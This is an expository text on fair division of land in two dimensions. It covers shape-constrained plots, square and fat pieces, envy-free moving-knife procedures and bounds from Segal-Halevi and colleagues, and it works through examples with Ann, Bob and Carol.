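Every procedure so far treats the cake as an interval, but land has two dimensions. The usual justification is that interval procedures also work on a field. If the interval runs across the field in some direction, say west to east, each of its points stands for a straight north–south line. An agent's value for the interval from 0 to $x$ is her value for all the land west of the line at $x$. These values are additive and no single line has any value, so the standard model applies. Each cut in the interval becomes a straight cut across the field, and every guarantee carries over. Segal-Halevi and colleagues quote Douglas Woodall's suggestion that readers who dislike a one-dimensional cake can imagine a solid one, cut by parallel planes at the same points.

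This projection always produces parallel strips. Suppose the six hours of airtime become six strips of a square field, each 100 metres wide and 600 metres long, with the same values for Ann, Bob and Carol as before. Last diminisher then gives Ann a strip 200 metres wide, which may be acceptable. But if 100 people divided the field and each valued all the land equally, each would get a strip 6 metres wide and 600 metres long. Segal-Halevi and colleagues give the example of a plot measuring 10 by 1,000 metres, which covers a hectare but has little room for a house.

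### When value depends on shape

To take shape into account, Segal-Halevi and colleagues assume that each agent can use only pieces of a certain kind, such as squares. Her value $v_i$ for land is still additive. But what she gets from a plot $Z$, her utility, is the value of the best usable piece inside it:

$$u_i(Z) = \max \{\, v_i(Y) : Y \text{ is usable and lies inside } Z \,\}.$$

Utility is not additive. For someone who wants as large a square house as possible, a plot of 20 by 20 metres is worth 400. If a fence splits it into two plots of 20 by 10 metres, each has room for a house of only 100 square metres, so the halves are worth 200 together. The parts can also be worth more than the whole. Two separate square plots are each useful on their own, but a person who can build on only one of them gains nothing from owning the other as well.

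This breaks the proof for last diminisher. When somebody leaves with a slice worth at most $1/n$ of the land to the others, they still value the rest at $(n-1)/n$ or more, but this value may lie in a narrow strip with no room for a useful square. For example, Ann's strip is worth 6 to her, but the best square in it has sides of 200 metres and is worth only 2, a ninth of the field.

Sometimes no procedure can give everyone a proportional share. Suppose two heirs inherit a square field of uniform quality, and each wants to build as large a house as possible. Each can use half the field if the houses may be rectangular, but if they must be square, the most both can get is a quarter each. A square that covers more than a quarter of the field has sides longer than half the field's, so it covers the centre of the field whatever its position or angle. Two such squares would therefore overlap.

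Cut-and-choose can leave the chooser with far less than a quarter of the value. Segal-Halevi and colleagues imagine a field of 100 by 100 metres with the sea to the west. The chooser wants a square plot for a house near the water, and her partner cuts the field parallel to the shore, one metre from the sea. Suppose everything she values lies in that first metre, spread evenly along the shore. The best square in the western plot is one metre by one metre and holds 1% of the value, while the eastern plot is worthless to her. A cut at right angles to the shore, halfway along it, would have left her a square with 50 metres of shore, worth half as much to her as the whole field.

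The chooser still envies nobody, because she took the plot she preferred. When value depends on shape, procedures in which people choose between pieces can remain envy-free, but they no longer guarantee anyone a positive fraction of the land.

### Borders and a rotating knife

The first geometric results concerned where a share lies rather than how wide it is. In 1983, Theodore Hill considered a disputed territory bordering $n$ countries. He proved that there is a division giving each country one piece that touches its own border and is worth at least $1/n$ by its own measure, if no country attaches value to any single point or to the territory's edge.

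The condition about the edge is necessary. Suppose four countries surround a square territory, and each cares only about the opposite edge. A piece that connects the northern country to the southern edge separates east from west, so the eastern country cannot reach the western edge.

Hill's proof did not show where to draw the borders. Anatole Beck published a procedure in 1987 that adapts last diminisher:

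1. A referee redraws the map so that the territory becomes a round disc. Every part of it keeps its value to each country.
2. Each country draws a circle around the centre that contains exactly $1/n$ of the value by its own measure.
3. The country with the smallest circle gets the land inside it, together with a corridor to its own border.
4. The other countries trim the corridor until none of them values the winner's whole share at more than $1/n$.
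5. They repeat the procedure with the rest of the territory.

The land inside the circle alone is enough for the winner. The others drew larger circles, so they value that land at less than $1/n$, and the winner can also have a narrow corridor. The corridor cuts through the surrounding ring, leaving a C-shaped region that is still in one piece and touches all the other countries. The referee can therefore redraw it as a disc for the next round. If several countries tie for the smallest circle, they need extra rounds of bidding in which they accept a smaller disc in return for a corridor. William Webb published another algorithm for the problem in 1990.

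These shares satisfy the border condition but can still be awkward. A country may get a patch of land in the middle of the territory that it can reach only through a very narrow corridor.

Robertson and Webb used the second dimension to remove envy among three people. Their procedure needs only one moving knife and two straight cuts:

1. Each person marks a north–south line with exactly a third of the land's value to the west of it. Whoever marked the westernmost line takes the land west of it.
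2. That person holds a knife over the rest so that it splits the rest into two parts of equal value to her, and slowly rotates it, keeping the parts equal.
3. One of the other two calls out when he too values the parts equally, and they cut there.
4. The third person chooses a part, and the caller takes the other.

After half a turn the two sides of the knife have changed places, so at some angle the caller must value them equally. The first person values all three shares at exactly a third. The other two value her share at a third or less and the rest at two thirds or more, and each gets at least half of the rest by their own measure.

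On the field of six strips, Ann marks the line at 200 metres and takes the land west of it. She then rotates a knife around the centre of the remaining land. When the knife points north, Bob values the two sides at 9 and 6. He calls stop when it points west to east, because he then values the sides equally. Carol chooses one of the two resulting plots, each 400 by 300 metres, and Bob gets the other. Bob values his plot at 7.5 and Carol values hers at 8, while Ann values every share at 6.

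Saul Levmore and Elizabeth Early Cook presented an earlier procedure for three people in 1981, which uses two moving knives at right angles to each other. It makes four cuts, so some people may get land in separate places.

### Last diminisher with squares

None of these procedures prevents thin shares. Erel Segal-Halevi, Shmuel Nitzan, Avinatan Hassidim and Yonatan Aumann therefore looked for procedures that give everyone a fat piece, one whose length is at most a fixed multiple of its width. They call a piece $R$-fat if it contains a square and lies inside a parallel square whose sides are at most $R$ times as long. A square is 1-fat, a circle is $\sqrt{2}$-fat, and Ann's strip of 200 by 600 metres is 3-fat.

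Their main tool is the mark auction. A referee announces a value and a geometric rule, such as "a square in the south-west corner". Each agent marks a piece that follows the rule and has exactly that value to her. The rule ensures that the marked pieces lie one inside another. Whoever marked the smallest piece takes it and gives up her claim to the rest, which the others divide. No money changes hands. If the rule is to mark a rectangle at one end of the land, the auction is the last diminisher procedure.

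If the rule requires a corner square, the rest of the land is L-shaped. The remaining agents still value it highly enough in total, but each needs a single square that holds enough of that value. Covering the land with squares solves this problem. If $m$ squares together cover a region, even with overlaps, at least one is worth at least $1/m$ of the region, because otherwise their values would add up to less than the value of the region.

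For two agents, this is enough to guarantee each a quarter of a square field. Suppose Ann and Bob divide a field with sides of 200 metres. Their values for its four quarters are as follows, spread evenly within each quarter:

| | South-west | South-east | North-west | North-east | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 36 |
| Bob | 25 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 36 |

The target is 9 for each person. The referee first asks both what the south-west quarter is worth to them. If only one values it at 9 or more, that person takes it. The other then values the remaining three quarters at more than 27 in total, so at least one of those quarters is worth more than 9 to them. If neither values the south-west quarter at 9 or more, the referee asks about another quarter.

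Here both value the south-west quarter at more than 9, so they hold a mark auction in its outer corner. Ann marks a square with sides of 75 metres and Bob one with sides of 60 metres, so Bob wins. Ann values his square at 5.76 and the rest of the field at 30.24. Three overlapping squares with sides of 140 metres, one in each of the other corners, cover the rest, so at least one is worth 10.08 or more to her. She takes the south-eastern one, which she values at 18.12.

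In general, the loser values the winning square at no more than a quarter of the field, because it lies inside the square she marked. The rest is worth at least three quarters to her, so the best of the three squares covering it is worth at least a quarter.

In this run, 42% of the field goes to nobody. Some waste is unavoidable with square plots, and Segal-Halevi and colleagues note that towns often leave land undivided for public use. The method also allows envy, as Bob values his own share at 9 and Ann's at 16.68.

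### More agents and fewer walls

The land's own boundary affects what a procedure can guarantee. Suppose the sea lies to the west and south, while the north and east open onto a desert into which plots may extend. Segal-Halevi and colleagues model such land as a quarter-plane, and they found exactly how much $n$ agents can be sure of there:

$$\frac{1}{2n-1}.$$

To reach this guarantee, they scale everyone's value for the land to $2n-1$ and aim to give each agent a square worth 1. In the first round, each agent marks a square worth 1 in the corner, and the smallest wins. The rest of the land now has two corners, one on each side of the winning square. After more rounds, its boundary looks like a staircase. When $m$ agents remain and the staircase has $c$ corners, each agent must value the land at

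$$2m + c - 2$$

or more. This is $2n-1$ at the start, when there is one corner.

In each later round, the agents mark a square worth 1 in every corner where they can, and the referee picks one of the smallest. Suppose the chosen square fits between the edges of its corner. The requirement falls by 2 because one agent leaves and rises by 1 because one corner becomes two, so it falls by 1 overall. Each remaining agent values the chosen square at 1 or less, so her loss is no greater than the drop in the requirement. When only one agent is left, she values the remaining land at $c$ or more. One large square in each corner is enough to cover this land, so at least one of these $c$ squares is worth 1 to her.

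Sometimes a square is too large for its corner, and removing it would leave land that is no longer a staircase. The procedure then also discards the strips of land between the square and the outer edges. Segal-Halevi and colleagues prove that the referee can always choose a square whose strips lie inside the smallest squares marked in other corners. A remaining agent then loses at most 1 in value from each discarded strip, but discarding the strip also removes one corner, so the requirement falls by 1.

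The proof that no procedure can guarantee more uses a desert in which only a few small pools of water have value. For two agents there are three equal pools, one in the corner of the quarter-plane and one along each wall, both at the same distance from the corner. Every square that touches two or more pools must cover the same point between the pools. Two squares that don't overlap can't both cover that point, so at least one agent gets water from at most one pool, which is a third of the total.

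For three agents, a tiny copy of the whole arrangement replaces the corner pool. This makes five pools, and at most two separate squares can each hold more than one pool's worth. Repeating the replacement adds two pools for each further agent, so there are $2n-1$ pools for $n$ agents, and at least one agent gets no more than one pool's worth.

Walls on all four sides make the problem harder. With pools in all four corners, the same argument shows that no procedure can guarantee every agent more than a $1/(2n)$ share. The best known procedure guarantees $1/(4n-4)$. The limit and the guarantee are equal for two agents, but for ten agents the limit is $1/20$ and the guarantee is $1/36$.

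The procedure for the walled square also uses what Segal-Halevi and colleagues call an eval auction. The referee names a part of the land, everybody reports its value, and the highest bidders share that part among themselves. He starts with half of the field, with everyone's total scaled to $4n-4$. For two or more winners, he finds the largest number $k$ such that $k$ agents each value this half at $4k-4$ or more. The others value it at less than $4k$, so the other half is worth more than

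$$(4n-4) - 4k = 4(n-k) - 4$$

to each of them, which is enough for a group of $n-k$. Both halves are 2-fat rectangles, and the procedure can cut them again in the same way. It resembles Even and Paz's method, except that the referee chooses the part and the bids determine how many people share it. If nearly all the value lies in one half, mark auctions separate off a piece for one agent at a time. They have to be designed so that the land left for the others never becomes too thin.

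The known bounds for square plots are as follows:

| Land | What a procedure can guarantee | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Four walls | $1/(4n-4)$ | $1/(2n)$ |
| Three walls | $1/(2n-1)$ | $1/(2n-1)$ |
| Two walls (quarter-plane) | $1/(2n-1)$ | $1/(2n-1)$ |
| One wall (half-plane) | $1/(2n-2)$ | $1/(\tfrac{3}{2}n-1)$ |
| No walls | $1/\max(2n-4,\,n)$ | $1/(\tfrac{10}{9}n-1)$ |

The last ceiling applies if the plots must be aligned with fixed axes. On land without walls, up to four agents can still get proportional shares. For five agents with axis-aligned plots, Segal-Halevi and colleagues prove a separate ceiling of one sixth, and their procedure reaches it.

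They conjecture that, with square plots and many agents, the most that everyone can be guaranteed is about half of a proportional share. On the walled square, this is already known if everyone values the land in the same way, because a procedure for that case guarantees $1/(2n)$. If agents value the land differently, the gap in the first row of the table still seems to be open.

Allowing rectangles hardly changes these figures if there is any limit on how thin they can be. On a walled square, the ceiling for $R$-fat rectangles is $1/(2n-1)$ for every finite $R$ of 2 or more. If rectangles may be arbitrarily thin, everyone can get $1/n$ by projection. People who will accept a plot up to a thousand times as long as it is wide may therefore still get only about half of what they could get without the limit.

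For other land, no guarantee of this kind is possible. Segal-Halevi and colleagues imagine Robinson Crusoe on a circular island where everything he values lies in a very thin strip along the shore. Any square on the island contains at most a tiny part of this strip, so even if he owned the whole island, he could use almost none of its value. For such land, they compare the value of each agent's share with that of the best square she could have alone. With $n$ agents, each can be sure of $1/(8n-6)$ of that square's value if all the plots must be parallel, whatever the shape of the land.

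### Knives that grow from the corners

Mark auctions can leave envy, as Bob's case shows, so the same four researchers generalised the moving knife to remove it. The land behind Dubins and Spanier's knife is always a rectangle. Their generalisation, the geometric knife function, is any rule that assigns a part $K(t)$ of the land to each moment $t$ between 0 and 1, as long as this part changes continuously.

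For a square field whose sides have length 1, Segal-Halevi and colleagues let two squares grow from opposite corners:

$$K(t) = [0,t]\times[0,t] \;\cup\; [1-t,1]\times[1-t,1].$$

Two squares in the other corners, with sides of length $1-t$, exactly cover the land that $K(t)$ has not reached. At every moment, therefore, four squares cover the field, two on each side of the knife's boundary. Two people can use this knife in a version of cut-and-choose:

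1. Ann stops the knife when the better of the two growing squares is worth as much to her as the better of the two shrinking ones.
2. Bob chooses either the growing or the shrinking pair, and takes the square he prefers from it.
3. Ann takes her preferred square from the other pair.

Ann always reaches a moment when she can stop, because the growing squares are empty at the start and cover the whole field at the end. She doesn't envy Bob, since the best square in each pair is worth the same to her. Bob doesn't envy Ann because he chose first. Each gets the best of the four squares by their own measure, and the four cover the field, so each has at least a quarter of the total value.

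On the 200-metre field, the squares grow from the south-west and north-east corners. Ann stops the knife when their sides are about 86 metres long. The south-western square and the south-eastern one, whose sides are about 114 metres, are then each worth 11.9 to her. Bob values these squares at 18.6 and 8.9, so he takes the south-western one and Ann gets the other. He has twice as much as in the mark auction, and neither envies the other.

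Two people who accept other shapes can be sure of more:

| Usable pieces on a square field | Guaranteed share for each of two people |
|---|---|
| Squares | 1/4 |
| 2-fat rectangles | 1/3 |
| 2-fat pieces of any shape | 1/2 |
| Rectangles of any proportions | 1/2 |

For 2-fat rectangles, the procedure starts by cutting the field in half and asking each person which half they prefer. If both want the same half, they divide it further, and if necessary a rectangle grows from a corner while two others cover the rest. There are never more than three rectangles to compare, so the best is worth at least a third.

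If any 2-fat shape is acceptable, each side of the knife can be a single usable piece, and both people get half. This extends to irregular land. If the land is $R$-fat, splitting the largest square inside it down the middle means each person's share can include enough of one half to be $2R$-fat, however irregular the share's outer edge.

All these guarantees are the best possible even if envy is allowed. For two people, preventing envy therefore does not lower the share that a procedure can guarantee. Somebody may still lose value on a particular plot, as Ann did when her share fell from 18.12 to 11.9.

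### Many people and many squares

For more than two people, Segal-Halevi and colleagues combine growing squares with the argument that Simmons used for single blocks. Each point of the triangle, or of its higher-dimensional counterpart, now describes how far several sets of squares have grown. Each person names the set that contains her best square. She never names an empty set, so Simmons's argument still works and leads to a division in which each person prefers a different set. Each person then takes her best square from that set.

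If $n$ is a power of two, the construction uses $n$ sets of $n$ squares. These $n^2$ squares cover the land, so everyone gets at least $1/n^2$ of its value without envy. For other numbers, the researchers add imaginary agents until the total is a power of two, and later leave their plots undivided. This less than doubles the number of agents, so each real agent still gets more than

$$\frac{1}{4n^2}.$$

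This is a weak guarantee for large groups. Ten people need six imaginary agents, which lowers the guaranteed share to 1/256, compared with 1/36 if envy is allowed. For three people, a construction with only ten squares guarantees 1/10, not far below the 1/8 that the mark-auction procedure guarantees. Nobody knows whether an envy-free division into squares can always give everyone a share of order $1/n$. Like Simmons's original, the argument reaches an exact envy-free division only in the limit.

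Larger groups can get full proportional shares without envy if they accept less compact plots. On a square field, each of $n$ people can have a $\lceil\sqrt{n}\,\rceil$-fat piece worth at least $1/n$. Ten people can have 4-fat pieces, which may have irregular outlines but are much more usable than the strips that projection would give them. The construction divides the field into a grid and ensures that each person's piece has room for one cell.

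The fatness has to grow at roughly this rate on some land. Suppose a square field has a long, narrow arm with a small pool at its end, and the pool holds slightly less than one person's fair share of the water. Whoever gets the pool also needs some water from the main field, so her piece must stretch along the whole arm, but it can contain only a small square. A proportional division would need such a piece even if it allowed envy.

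### Three pools and two people

If plots may have any shape, Weller's theorem guarantees a division that is both envy-free and Pareto-efficient. If plots must be square, such a division may not exist, even for two people with identical tastes. Segal-Halevi and colleagues prove this with the example of a square field that is barren except for three equal pools.

One arrangement that works is a field of 100 by 100 metres with three pools, each about a metre wide. The pools are in the south-west corner, on the southern edge 60 metres east of that corner, and on the western edge 90 metres north of it. Ann and Bob each want a square plot, with sides parallel to those of the field, that contains as much water as possible.

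A plot with more than a third of the water must touch at least two pools. Every such square covers the centre of the field, so Ann and Bob cannot both have one. Since they have the same preferences, an envy-free division must give them equal amounts of water, and therefore at most one pool's worth each. Ann could instead take a 65-metre square in the south-west corner, which contains two pools, and Bob could take a small square around the third. Ann would gain and Bob would lose nothing, so the envy-free division is not efficient, but Bob would then envy Ann.

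On an interval, Gale's theorem would rule out this conflict for single blocks, because Ann and Bob agree about the value of every part. On land, the conflict comes entirely from the shape rule. If Ann gave up one of her two pools, it would not help Bob unless a square plot for him could include it.

### Convex plots and straight cuts

Many later results require plots to be convex, meaning that a person can walk straight between any two points of her land without leaving it. *High-dimensional envy-free partitions* (2023) proves that if $n$ is a prime power, such as 3, 4 or 5, then $n$ people can divide a plane into convex pieces of equal area so that nobody envies anybody. In three dimensions, one division can serve two groups of $n$ people at once, with no envy within either group. For other values of $n$, such as 6, a version with a slightly weaker fairness condition holds.

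These results do not replace the guarantees for fat pieces, because parallel strips are convex and can be very thin. They also show only that suitable divisions exist.

Some results also limit the number or direction of the cuts. McGinnis and Zerbib prove that $2k$ people can divide a plane proportionally into convex regions by cutting along $k$ straight lines. Six people can therefore use three lines, whereas projection would use five parallel cuts. The shares can also be unequal, with a minimum fixed in advance for each region, in order around the plane, as long as these minimums add up to the whole. Some placement of the lines and assignment of the regions then gives each person a region she values at its fixed minimum or more. The people cannot choose beforehand who gets which share.

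Soberón and Yu studied cuts whose directions are fixed in advance. The first line separates one share from the rest of the land, the next separates another from what remains, and so on. They showed that there are always positions for the lines that make the division fair. Parallel lines divide the land into strips, but a planner can vary the directions to get other shapes.

Advani and Asudeh (2026), in *Splitting Planar Necklaces with Few Straight Cuts*, count the straight cuts for a different kind of division. They consider red and blue points in the plane, which might be facilities in a service area, and $k$ agents who must each get the same number of points of each colour. Every cut runs across the entire plane, and an agent may receive several separate regions. Projection onto a line solves the problem with $2(k-1)$ cuts. Their algorithm needs at most

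$$k + \log_2(k+1) - 2.$$

For seven agents, this is 8 cuts instead of 12. Some arrangements need at least $k-1$ cuts, or 6 for seven agents. In one such arrangement, all the points lie on a circle, with the red ones in one arc and the blue ones in the other. An equal division must then cut the circle in at least $2(k-1)$ places, and a straight line crosses a circle at most twice.

When $k$ is a power of two, $k-1$ cuts are always enough. By the ham sandwich theorem, a single line can halve both colours at once, and the procedure then halves each part again. For other values of $k$, Advani and Asudeh leave a small gap between the upper and lower bounds. Their algorithm is fast even for large sets of points, but it doesn't address envy between people with different tastes, since every point of a given colour counts the same for everybody.

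### Plots that must be kept apart

Some uses of land also require a minimum distance between neighbouring plots. *Keep Your Distance* (2021) shows that no fixed fraction of the land's value can then be guaranteed to everyone. If all the value lies within a circle narrower than the required distance, only one person can receive any of it.

A different standard, the "1-out-of-$k$ fair share", takes this into account. A person's share is the most she can secure by dividing the land into $k$ separated plots of the required shape and receiving the one she values least. If all the value lies in one small spot, this share is zero for any $k$ above 1, so any plot meets the standard for her.

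AIhub's *allocating fair shares of land* (2021) reports that land can always be divided among $N$ people into separated squares so that each person gets her 1-out-of-$k$ share, with $k = 4N-5$. For three people, $k = 7$, so each one imagines dividing the land into seven separated squares and is sure to get a plot at least as good as the worst of them. The known guarantee is much weaker when the plots may be any rectangles with sides parallel to the land's, and turning its proof into a finite algorithm has a further drawback.
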